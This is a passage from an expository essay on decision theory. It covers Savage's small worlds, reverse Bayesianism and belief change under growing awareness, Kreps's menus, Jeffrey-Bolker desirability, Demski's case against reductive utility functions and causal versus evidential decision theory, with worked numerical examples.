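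Their result makes the theory less demanding but does not solve the ferry problem. "Boat hire whatever happens" counts as a constant act in the small world because its description is the same in every coarse state. If the agent pairs it with "nothing", bets again give R a probability of 2/3. The agent needs a pair of consequences whose worth, as well as description, stays the same across states. Savage had noticed that one such pair would be enough to turn a pseudo-microcosm into a microcosm, but he conceded that even using the idea of a grand-world consequence means taking the grand world rather seriously.

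### Shafer's criticism and Joyce's standard

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) questioned whether Savage's postulates have the authority their defenders claim. Experiments had shown that people often violate them, as in Allais's problem. The usual reply was that evidence about how people do choose cannot refute a theory of how they ought to choose. Shafer answered that Savage's argument itself relies on empirical assumptions, and that the evidence had refuted them. In his view, people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small world itself as they work on a problem.

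On this account, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the person's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. It fails for the ferry bet because the value of the boat hire depends on the event the agent is betting on, whereas a gambler's chips are worth the same whichever number comes up.

Shafer's view also weakens the charge of inconsistency. If the cook had no opinion about most of the 36 acts before somebody asked, a conflict among the answers may show only that the questions were unfamiliar. The small world can still be useful, since a constructed argument can be a good one, but somebody has to defend the construction on grounds other than the postulates.

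The philosopher James Joyce proposed a standard for such a defence in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). A small-world choice is justified when the agent expects it to match the choice she would make in the grand world. Consistent preferences are not enough to meet this standard. The agent who took the sure 0.35 had them, but she would no longer be justified once she suspected that fog both delays ferries and spoils boat trips.

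An agent who could work out her grand-world choice would not need a small world. Joyce's standard avoids this problem because it requires only an expectation about that choice, and people often have good reason to expect a particular result from a calculation they haven't performed. Someone who buys a numbered lottery ticket can be confident that the weather, the ferry and the history of Rome won't change which ticket is best, and can set them aside together.

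Rough limits can also be enough to settle a choice. Suppose the agent knows that R has a probability of 0.5 and that boat hire is worth 0.6 on average, and always between 0 and 1, but has no idea how its worth depends on the ferry. Its average worth when the ferry is on time and when it is late must add up to 1.2, so the first lies between 0.2 and 1, and the bet on R is worth between 0.1 and 0.5. She can therefore take a sure alternative worth 0.55, or refuse one worth 0.05, and expect the grand-world choice to agree. If the alternative is worth 0.35, which lies within the range, she has to find out more about the fog.

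When the limits don't settle the question, she can refine the small world by adding the one or two factors most likely to affect her choice, and see whether it changes. In the ferry problem, adding the weather raises the value of the bet from 0.3 to the correct 0.4. But the refined problem is another small world, and she must again judge whether it is large enough. Joyce's standard defines what this judgement has to get right but doesn't provide a method for making it.

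It also presupposes that she would make a definite choice in the grand world. If Savage is right that the largest world is hopelessly vague, or if Shafer is right that people construct their preferences as they go, there may be no such choice for her small-world choice to match. A weaker version, which seems easier to defend, requires the agent to expect that no refinement she could reasonably carry out would reverse her decision. She can apply this version without surveying the grand world, but it doesn't protect her against possibilities she has never conceived of.

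## Preferences when new possibilities come to mind

Savage's small worlds group together states that the agent could describe in more detail. But an agent can also leave out a possibility because it has never occurred to her. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness, and they call it awareness growth when the possibility comes to mind.

Conditionalisation, the usual rule for updating beliefs, does not apply when an agent thinks of a new possibility. Under this rule, an agent who learns A changes her probability for B to P(A and B)/P(A), so she must already have a probability for A. She has none for a possibility she has never considered, and the probabilities of those she has considered already sum to 1.

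### Expansion and refinement

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) describe someone deciding whether to see tonight's film at the local cinema. She thinks it will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If she realises that it could also be a drama, she adds two more, which is an expansion. If she realises instead that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, her four possibilities become eight, which is a refinement.

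In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for when an agent becomes aware of new acts or consequences. In their model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence expands the set to 3² = 9 states, the four old ones and five new ones. Adding a third act to the original two, with still only two consequences, refines the set into 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits according to which consequence the new act would have.

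An agent may also discover that something she considered impossible can happen. In Panama, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the disease but not about the link between them. Karni and Vierø treat such a discovery as raising a state's probability from zero, which conditionalisation cannot do.

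### The axioms and what they preserve

At each level of awareness, the agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility theory. Three further axioms connect her preferences before and after a discovery:

- Invariant risk preferences: she ranks lotteries over the old consequences as she did before.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same consequence in every new state, she ranks them by what they do in the old states, as she did before. A matching axiom covers newly discovered links.
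- Projection consistency: when a new act splits the old states, she ranks bets on the resulting groups as she ranked the same bets on the original states.

It follows that the relative probabilities of the old states stay the same. If π₀ gives her probabilities before an expansion and π₁ gives them afterwards, then for any old states s and t that she considered possible,

π₁(s)/π₁(t) = π₀(s)/π₀(t).

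If the new states have a total probability of δ, each old state keeps a fraction 1 − δ of its former probability. In a refinement, the old states still cover every possibility, so the probabilities of the pieces of each one add up to its former probability.

Suppose the film-goer gives a thriller a probability of 0.6 and a comedy 0.4. She then thinks of dramas and gives them 0.1. The other two share the remaining 0.9 in the old proportion:

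| Film | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Comedy | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Drama | – | 0.1 |

A thriller is still one and a half times as likely as a comedy. If she later learns that the film isn't a drama, conditionalisation returns her probability for a thriller to 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism".

The utilities of old consequences also carry over, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of the scale. Suppose a thriller is worth 10 to her, a comedy 0 and an evening at home 5. After she thinks of dramas, the utility of staying at home must still be halfway between the other two. But the theorem doesn't determine the utility of a drama, x. Going out used to be worth 6 and is now worth 5.4 + 0.1x, so she should stay at home if x is below −4, even though every old ratio and utility is unchanged.

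The theorem doesn't determine the figure of 0.1 either. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same gap, since it doesn't determine the probabilities an agent starts with. In both cases, one can derive the missing numbers once the agent has ranked the acts.

The stability of utilities is an assumption, and a 2017 experiment by Ma and Schipper failed to reject it. However, Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that the participants discovered only additional outcomes in some lotteries, and nothing that might transform their outlook.

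The assumption also looks less secure when a consequence turns out to be coarse. Suppose the film-goer values seeing a French film at 6 and then realises that easy French would be worth 9 and hard French 1. Her old figure is right only if easy French has a probability of 5/8, since 9 × 5/8 + 1 × 3/8 = 6. If she now considers the two equally likely, a French film is worth 5. Karni and Vierø's model adds consequences but never splits them, so it doesn't cover this case, which is common for anybody who values things under broad descriptions.

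### When the new possibility is evidence

Steele and Stefánsson deny that rationality always requires an agent to keep the old ratios between its probabilities when it becomes aware of a new possibility. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after she told you she was working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You now think an affair is less likely, relative to their just being warm friends, than you did before.

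Suppose you start with probabilities of 0.8 for an affair and 0.2 for friendship. Then you give the party 0.5, and assume that it would mean they are only friends. The old explanations shrink to 0.4 and 0.1, so their ratio is still 4:1. But friendship now includes the party, which raises its total to 0.6 and makes the ratio of affair to friendship 2:3. This is consistent with Karni and Vierø's theorem, because their ratios concern individual states and friendship has gained a new one. But it counts against extending their rule to every pair of incompatible propositions, as some philosophers have done.

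Refinement can be harder on the rule. When the film-goer realises that the dialogue may be easy or hard, it also strikes her that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chose something easy. She associates easy dialogue with thrillers. If easy dialogue has a probability of 0.8, and a thriller has a probability of 0.75 given easy dialogue and 0.3 given hard, then a thriller now has a probability of

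0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66.

Under reverse Bayesianism it should have stayed at 0.6. She knew about the owner all along, but she couldn't connect this knowledge with the genre until she thought about the dialogue.

One can save reverse Bayesianism by dividing the film-goer's change into two steps. She first becomes aware of the new distinction, leaving the ratios unchanged, and then learns something. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) presents a model of this kind, which adds conditionalisation to reverse Bayesianism, but grants that becoming aware of something can itself be informative. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial when nothing prompts it. This seems right for the film-goer, who has received no evidence since she thought of the dialogue. It is less clear for their example from physics, in which awareness of special relativity changed physicists' confidence in claims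 about the speed of light, because the physicists also came to accept the theory, presumably in part because of evidence.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity. It requires the agent's new probabilities, conditional on the possibilities she already recognised, to equal her old ones. The party example satisfies it, since the probabilities of the old possibilities are still in the ratio 4:1. In a refinement, though, the old possibilities cover everything, so the principle again requires the probability of a thriller to stay at 0.6. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject it for refinements and leave open whether it holds for expansions.

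### The tenant and the coin

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) presents two cases that have the same formal structure but seem to require different answers. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You assign probability 0.5 to the singer being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also assign 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

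In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign probability 0.5 to each of heads, tails and "lion". Then you become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead.

If all the old ratios must hold, the new possibility gets no probability. The landlord and "a tenant" were equally likely and still cover every possibility, so each stays at 0.5. The landlord and Bob were equally likely too, so Bob also stays at 0.5, which leaves 0 for the other tenant. By the same argument, Stonehenge gets probability 0.

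Which ratio should give way differs between the two cases. The figures for the new possibilities below are only illustrative.

| Shower | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Other tenant | – | 0.2 | Stonehenge | – | 0.1 |
| Any tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a 2019 draft, Steele and Stefánsson limited reverse Bayesianism to comparisons that the new possibility has no bearing on, and gave a formal test for identifying them. Mahtani shows that the test gives the right answer in the shower case, but in the coin case it makes tails more likely than heads merely because the tails side has two possible designs. She concludes that no formal restriction will work for both cases.

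Her explanation is that people have attitudes to propositions they have never consciously considered. Someone visiting a communal building for the first time would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished, even if neither had ever thought about whether another tenant lived there. She argues that these dispositions help determine how probabilities should change. She doesn't claim that this account covers radically new concepts.

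The coin case may have a simpler explanation, which is that you already know the toss is fair whatever the coin's design. You have no such reason to think that landlords and tenants sing equally often. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but you consciously believe different things about what produces the outcomes.

### Replies and catch-alls

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by separating two tasks. The agent first revises the set of possibilities and then extends her beliefs to it, and Roussos argues that we need an account of the revision before we can give a rule for the beliefs. We can apply this idea to the two cases by treating the other tenant as an expansion and Stonehenge as a refinement of tails. Keeping the ratios of the old states then gives the right answer in both. But the answers now depend mostly on the choice between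 expansion and refinement, which the old probabilities don't determine.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson (2024) argues that all awareness growth is refinement. On this view, someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or poetry also has a catch-all possibility, "something else". When they think of short stories, they split the catch-all into "short stories" and "something else still". Critics object that nobody has a principled way to give "something else" a probability. De Canson replies that the formal theory cannot distinguish catch-alls from ordinary negations such as "it will not rain", which nobody finds troubling.

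In an example from Schipper, an agent draws balls from an urn. She expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4 and a new colour with probability 1/4. After she draws a green ball, she can keep her probabilities for red and blue and divide the remaining 1/4 between green and colours still unknown. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) gives a condition on preferences that is equivalent to reverse Bayesianism in this kind of sampling.

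To make choices using a catch-all, an agent must also assign it a utility, and it is hard to say how good "something else" would be. Karni and Vierø (2016) still include such a utility in a model of agents who expect to discover consequences they can't yet describe. The film-goer's thriller shows that calling every change a refinement doesn't justify keeping the ratios.

Schipper's own criticism concerns agents who are slightly unsure of their probabilities. Suppose an agent has 90 per cent confidence in a view that gives p a probability of 1/2 and 10 per cent in a view that gives it 2/3, and she always acts on the view she trusts most. She then becomes aware of a further proposition q. If the first view can be extended to q in ten ways, each extension gets 9 per cent, while the only extension of the second view keeps the full 10 per cent. She therefore switches to 2/3, although her confidence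 in each original view is unchanged. The switch depends on her acting on a single view, since an agent who averages over both gives p a probability of about 0.52 before and after.

### Keeping options open

An agent who expects surprises can prepare for them without naming them, by keeping her options open. The economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how to recover an agent's own set of states from this behaviour. The agent ranks menus, which are sets of options from which she will choose later. Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse, and that if adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to any larger menu brings none either. Her ranking then fits a formula

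V(A) = Σ maxₐ U(a, s),

where the sum runs over subjective states s and the maximum over the options a in menu A. A subjective state here is something like a future mood, and the agent picks the best option for whichever mood she turns out to be in.

Different sets of Kreps's states can represent the same preferences. Suppose cinema passes admit the holder to one, two or three genres, and a film-goer always prefers a pass that covers more genres. She could have three equally likely moods, in each of which a different genre is worth 1 and the others nothing. The passes are then worth 1/3, 2/3 and 1. She could instead have six equally likely moods, one for each ranking of the genres, with the genres worth 2, 1 and 0 in order of rank. The passes are then worth 1, 5/3 and 2, which gives the same preferences over passes.

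Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries and adding a form of Independence. With three moods, a two-genre pass is as good as a fair coin toss between the one-genre and three-genre passes. With six moods, the two-genre pass is better than the toss, since 5/3 is more than 3/2. Enough such comparisons determine which moods the agent allows for, but not their probabilities, because making a mood more likely affects her choices in the same way as making her care more in that mood.

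This method reveals how finely the agent currently divides the future, even if she cannot describe the divisions herself. It gives no rule for changing those divisions, and no menu can include an option that has never occurred to her.

### A default that reasons can override

No rule that uses only the old probabilities can be correct in general, because the tenant and coin examples start from the same probabilities but call for different responses. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, likewise argues that rationality constrains responses to awareness growth much less than responses to evidence. But some responses are still wrong, as when the film-goer thinks of dramas and then doubles the odds of a comedy against a thriller for no reason.

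Steele and Stefánsson allow that the ratios should hold where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. This condition has content because people can often judge relevance beforehand, from what they know about coins or cinema owners. It would be empty if "irrelevant" only meant that the ratio doesn't change. This supports a default on which the agent keeps the old ratios unless she can give a reason why the new possibility favours one old state over another. Similarly, she can keep the utility of an old consequence unless it turns out to cover cases that differ in ways she cares about.

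The default also has to give way when a discovery eliminates old possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow for this, and in their version only the surviving states keep their ratios. (A later section deals with concepts that turn out to refer to nothing.)

If we accept such a default, we have to qualify the demand that a choice stay the same under refinement. Suppose the film-goer doesn't care how hard the dialogue is, and an evening at home is worth 6.3 to her. Going out is worth 6 before she thinks about the dialogue, so she stays in, but 6.6 afterwards, so she goes. Her choice changes without any mistake on her part, because the difficulty of the dialogue is evidence about the genre, which she does care about. The demand should therefore cover only added facts that neither matter to the agent nor bear on anything that does.

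## Jeffrey's theory of desirability without complete worlds

The film-goer put a value on "a French film" before she thought about whether the dialogue might be easy or hard. Savage treated such a loose description as shorthand for something in a more detailed world. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) presented a theory in which she can value "a French film" just as she thinks of it. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms and the main theorem in 1966 and 1967.

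Jeffrey attached probability and desirability to propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". He treated states, acts and consequences all as propositions, whereas Savage kept the three apart. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I take an umbrella". Desirability measures how much the agent would welcome learning that a proposition is true.

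### The averaging rule

For any two incompatible propositions A and B,

des(A or B) = [P(A)·des(A) + P(B)·des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Dividing by P(A) + P(B) turns the two probabilities into probabilities given that A or B is true. The desirability of "A or B" is therefore the value the agent expects if she learns only that A or B is true.

Suppose a walker expects drizzle tomorrow with probability 0.2, dry weather with probability 0.6 and a storm with probability 0.2. Drizzle has a desirability of −5 and dry weather 10. "No storm" means drizzle or dry weather, so its desirability is

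(0.2 × −5 + 0.6 × 10) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 5/0.8 = 6.25.

She then divides dry weather into two equally likely kinds, sunny (worth 14) and cloudy (worth 6). The calculation becomes

(0.2 × −5 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.3 × 6) / 0.8 = 6.25,

and nothing has changed. Any other division gives the same answer, as long as the parts of dry weather still average 10.

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, but it is convenient to assign a desirability of 0 to anything certain to be true, since learning it is no news. "Storm or no storm" is certain, so 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × des(storm) = 0, and the desirability of a storm is −25.

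Jeffrey's theory does not require any proposition to serve as a final outcome. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of a consequence. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and that the value of a swim with cramp depends on how likely she is to drown. Savage's method requires someone to decide where to stop adding such detail, whereas Jeffrey's agent can stop anywhere, because the desirability of the swim already averages over whatever might follow it.

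Jeffrey's rule also guards against the mistake in the ferry problem, where the agent undervalued the bet by estimating a probability and a utility separately. Under the rule, she has to value "I get boat hire and the ferry is on time" as one proposition, which leads to the correct figure. She doesn't have to mention the weather, but her value for that proposition has to reflect it.

### Bolker's axioms

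Bolker's theorem starts with a collection of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the disjunction ("or") of any members, even infinitely many. The agent ranks all of them except the impossible one. Bolker also required the collection to be atomless, which means that every proposition the agent ranks divides into more specific ones.

A complete world would be a proposition that settles every question and can't be divided further, so an atomless collection contains none. We can picture its propositions as regions of a dial, treating two regions as the same if their difference has zero size. Every region contains smaller ones, and a single point doesn't count as a region. The usual justification for assuming the collection is atomless is that the agent can always make a proposition more specific by adding how another coin toss would land.

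Four axioms govern the ranking:

- Ordering: the agent ranks all the propositions, without cycles.
- Continuity: if a series of ever wider or ever narrower propositions closes in on A, all but the first few are better than anything strictly worse than A and worse than anything strictly better.
- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A is better, "A or B" lies strictly between them. If they are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each.
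- Impartiality: if A and B are equally good, and joining each to some third proposition that is better or worse than they are gives equally good results, then so does joining each to any other. (The propositions joined must be incompatible.)

The Impartiality axiom concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B are each worth 4 and C is worth 10. If A and C each have probability 0.1 and B has 0.2, "A or C" is worth 7 and "B or C" only 6, because A is less probable than B and so leaves more weight on C. The two disjunctions are equally good only when A and B are equally probable, and Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every choice of C. Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome considers it no worse than Savage's P4, which also makes sense mainly to someone who already accepts expected utility.

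Averaging plays much of the role that Independence plays in the VNM theorem, but it is less demanding. VNM agents have to compare mixtures of outcomes in any proportions. In Bolker's theorem, each proposition already has its own probability, so the agent never has to imagine a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Averaging also does not directly conflict with the common preferences in Allais's problem.

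Jeffrey's axioms require every proposition in the ranking to have a positive probability. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be worth exactly as much as A, which would violate Averaging. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this requirement unpalatable because game theory and the theory of choice over time both need events of probability zero. They also object that Jeffrey blurs the differences between states, acts and consequences without solving the problem of how to formalise them.

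*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a forum essay, defends the same two features. It argues that a theory should include every proposition the agent can entertain, even those about her own acts, and leave out whatever she considers impossible. Savage's framework does neither. It gives the agent no probability for her own choice, and it requires her to rank acts she considers impossible, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

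### Preferences that fit several sets of beliefs

If an agent satisfies the axioms, there are probabilities and desirabilities that obey the averaging rule and reproduce her ranking, but they are less unique than Savage's. Give certainty a desirability of 0, as before, and let k be any number for which 1 + k·des(A) is positive for every proposition A. Then

P′(A) = P(A) · [1 + k·des(A)] and des′(A) = des(A) / [1 + k·des(A)]

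represent the same preferences. (We can also multiply all the desirabilities by a positive number.) For the walker, k can be 0.02 or −0.02 if none of her propositions is worth as much as 50 or as little as −50.

| Weather | P and des | With k = 0.02 | With k = −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle | 0.2 and −5 | 0.18 and −5.56 | 0.22 and −4.55 |
| Dry | 0.6 and 10 | 0.72 and 8.33 | 0.48 and 12.5 |
| Storm | 0.2 and −25 | 0.10 and −50 | 0.30 and −16.67 |

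In each row, the product of probability and desirability stays the same. The walker's preferences therefore don't reveal whether she thinks a storm is more likely than drizzle, less likely, or equally likely. Someone who dreads storms but hardly expects them ranks everything the same way as someone who expects them more and minds them less.

Savage avoided this result by having people rank bets that pay the same prize on different events, whether or not such bets could exist. Jeffrey's theory leaves out those bets, so it uses less information about the agent. This is a serious defect for economists who think preference is the only attitude that behaviour reveals. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) interprets it as a formal statement of a real problem, which is that observed behaviour doesn't settle what somebody believes and wants.

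Uniqueness is restored if the desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, since only k = 0 then keeps every new probability positive. James Joyce restores it by adding the agent's judgements of which propositions are more probable, and Richard Bradley by adding conditional propositions such as "if it rains, the match is off". Joyce doesn't regard the original lack of uniqueness as a fault, because he sees no reason why sensible conditions on preference should fix a person's beliefs.

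### Reductive utility

The AI researcher Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, used Jeffrey's theory against a view he called reductive utility. It has three tenets:

1. An agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, made of quarks or whatever the basic material turns out to be.
2. The agent's preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers.
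3. The function is computable, so that a program which reads a description of a world can print its utility to any desired precision.

Demski admitted that he might be attacking a straw man. But Ben Pace, who reviewed the essay, wrote that he had held the view himself and felt dread when he read the description of it.

Under the second tenet, someone who values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. They also cannot be unsure how good a fully described world is, unless moral facts are part of that world or follow from what is in it.

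Demski's alternative starts from what the agent can think about. People infer tables from what they see and touch, and they also infer quarks from experience, through more steps. Both are latent variables in the sense used earlier, and propositions about either can have a probability and a desirability. A person can therefore want a sturdy table without first translating "table" into physics. Demski found it hard to believe that humans have a utility function even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

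Even if we reintroduce worlds, the agent doesn't have to evaluate complete ones. Samet and Schmeidler note that a 1936 theorem of Marshall Stone's lets us represent any such collection of propositions as sets of points, which we may call worlds, but the agent has no preferences about the individual points.

### The button that nobody may ever push

The third tenet excludes some preferences that are easy to describe. In Demski's example, pushing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with 0 for each day without a push and 1 for the day of the push.

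Suppose a program could compute this utility to within 1. Given the string of zeros, it would have to print a number near −10 after reading some finite number of digits, say the first thousand. It would then print the same number for a string with a thousand zeros followed by a 1, whose utility is 10. So no such program exists. A computable utility function can't depend on whether something ever happens, unless the event's effect on utility shrinks toward zero the later it happens.

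An agent can still have well-behaved expectations about the button. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pushing, and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ... to pushing on day 1, 2, 3, .... After n days without a push, its probability that it will ever push is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), and its expected utility is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
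| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

The agent can compute each expected utility quickly, without examining an endless history. Since pushing now is worth 10, it pushes at once. The expected utilities approach −10, the value of never pushing, as Bolker's continuity axiom requires. Preferences about the button are thus continuous over propositions but discontinuous over histories.

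The example depends less on Jeffrey's theory than it first appears to. Demski acknowledged that an agent with ordinary worlds and an uncomputable utility function over them could compute the same expectations. He later explained that he had combined three separate points for illustration and so set up a false dichotomy. The points are that one can define beliefs on propositions without starting from worlds, that one can define utility the same way, and that an uncomputable utility function seems less strange if one starts from expectations.

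### Logical induction

Demski preferred to go a step further and use logical induction. Jeffrey's axioms treat logically equivalent propositions as one, so an agent that satisfies them must already know every logical consequence of what it believes. Logical induction assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical claims that a reasoner hasn't yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with a feasible amount of computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

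In this setting, Demski replaced the utility function with an uncertain quantity that the agent keeps estimating. The agent may revise its estimates however it likes, as long as nobody can exploit them too easily. It approaches coherence as it thinks longer, whereas Bolker's axioms require full coherence from the start.

This doesn't ensure that the agent ever pushes the button. If delay brings some benefit, the agent could delay forever while always expecting to push the button later, since no finite number of days without a push contradicts "I will push it eventually". Demski regarded such an agent as coherent but fallible. He thought people might still object strongly if a system they had built behaved this way, and he left open how they could train it not to.

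### What the propositions are and where their values come from

In a review posted under Demski's essay, a reviewer agrees that tying utility to microscopic physics is a real problem, because an agent would have to redefine its preferences whenever its understanding of physics improved. But the reviewer finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey's theory, and says a complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and prove that the result gives useful guidance. The reviewer also argues that solving the problem doesn't require giving up utility functions, and cites infra-Bayesian physicalism, which a later section describes.

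Jeffrey's theory answers part of the question about observations. When an agent learns E, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E", apart from the choice of zero. If the walker learns that tomorrow will be sunny, the desirability of dry weather rises from 10 to 14, her old value for dry and sunny weather. This rule works only if she had a value for the conjunction beforehand. It doesn't explain where the first values came from or how to value something she has only just thought of, so it doesn't answer the objection about language.

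The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and argues that expectations can be uncomputable as well. Suppose coin flips choose a computer program, and the button gets pushed on day n if the program halts after n steps. For any given day, the chance of a push is computable, because a program can read only a limited amount of its code in n steps, which leaves finitely many cases to check. But the chance that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, and no program can compute it to arbitrary precision.

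If q is the unknown chance, leaving the button to the machine is worth 20q − 10. An agent can run more programs for longer to get lower bounds that rise towards q. It will therefore eventually find out if the machine is better than some sure alternative, but no general method is certain to reveal when the machine is worse. Demski's agent could avoid this problem because its probabilities were simple and it could push the button itself.

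Preferences of this kind cause trouble even if we set computability aside. Suppose pushing on day t is worth 10 − 1/t, and never pushing is worst of all. Then there is no best plan, because pushing a day later is always worth slightly more. I find the reviewer's doubts about the button persuasive, but they don't affect the case for valuing tables and friendships directly, which doesn't depend on uncomputable utilities.

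### Acts as news and acts as causes

Treating acts as propositions leads to a well-known dispute. In a case that Broome takes from David Lewis, you and your twin each choose whether to act nice or nasty, and you care only about your own payoff.

| Your act | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 5 | 0 |
| Nasty | 7 | 1 |

You and she think so alike that there is, say, a 0.9 probability that she will do whatever you do. The desirability of acting nice is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and that of acting nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Evidential decision theory recommends the most desirable act, so an agent who follows it acts nice. Yet your choice has no effect on hers, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nasty. Most people conclude that the evidential recommendation is based on treating a sign of a good result as a cause of one. Broome adds that many free-rider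 problems have the same structure, such as whether to join a union when people much like you face the same choice.

According to Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Jeffrey long held that decision theory should make no use of causal notions. He first tried to deal with Newcomb problems through ratificationism, the doctrine that an agent should choose only an act she would still prefer once she had decided on it. Later he argued that Newcomb problems aren't real decisions. Joyce replies that ratificationist arguments, where they are valid, presuppose causal decision theory.

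A causal theorist could calculate with fixed probabilities for your twin's act. If nice and nasty each have probability 0.5, acting nice is worth 2.5 and acting nasty 4. But if the possibilities are divided into "she acts as I do" and "she doesn't", with probabilities fixed at 0.9 and 0.1, the values are 4.5 and 1.6 again, so the recommendation changes to acting nice just because the possibilities were described differently. Excluding the second division requires saying that whether she acts as you do is partly up to you, which is a causal judgement.

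Joyce's version keeps propositions as the objects of preference but changes the probabilities. He asks how probable each proposition would be if you performed the act, holding fixed whatever the act does not influence. If you suppose that you act nice, your twin is still equally likely to act nice or nasty, so "she acts as I do" now has a probability of 0.5. Acting nice then has a value of 2.5 and acting nasty a value of 4 under both partitions, and the verdict no longer depends on the choice of partition.

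Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, wrote that the main weakness of causal decision theory had been the lack of a theorem like Bolker's, and set out to supply one. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise separates Jeffrey's framework from the rule for choosing an act, and allows either a causal or an evidential rule within it. Broome instead reads Jeffrey's theory as a theory of valuation. On this reading, learning that you were going to act nice would be good news, even if acting nasty is the rational choice.

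The dispute matters for coarse descriptions because Jeffrey's propositions include no labels for causal relations. "She acts nice" and "she acts as I do" belong equally to the collection. An agent who accepts the causal rule has to know, at the level of description she is using, what her acts influence as well as what they are evidence for.

### Making room for abstractions

Most of the concerns raised so far are easy to state in Jeffrey's theory. "Ben rightfully owns the house" can have a different desirability from "the archive names Ben". If the first has desirability 1 and its negation 0, and there is a 0.75 probability that Ben rightfully owns the house given that the archive names him, the second has desirability 0.75. "My sister could overrule me if she objected" can also be a proposition, even if she never objects, as long as the agent's language can express such conditionals.

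The theory doesn't explain what makes the proposition about Ben true. The agent's probabilities have to encode the rules of property, for instance as certainty that Ben owns the house given that Ann owned it and freely signed it over to him. An agent could satisfy every axiom and still believe that signing a house over doesn't transfer ownership. The theory can therefore rank propositions about a protocol abstraction, but it doesn't supply the rules that define the abstraction.

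The axioms also exclude little behaviour. An agent may give the highest desirability to the proposition "my actions match this policy", which is Shah's construction in Jeffrey's terms. If the agent has no such proposition, the construction can't describe her real preferences, but an observer who is free to choose the propositions can always add it. The axioms still forbid some combinations of preferences, such as ranking "no storm" above both dry weather and drizzle.

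Jeffrey's theory handles the practical problem of evaluating whole worlds better than Savage's does. The walker can compare "no storm" with "a storm" without describing the rest of the day. Nobody can keep an entire atomless collection of propositions coherent, and Demski conceded that even the expectations can become extremely hard to compute. But an agent can check the few propositions that bear on a choice and correct any conflicts she finds.

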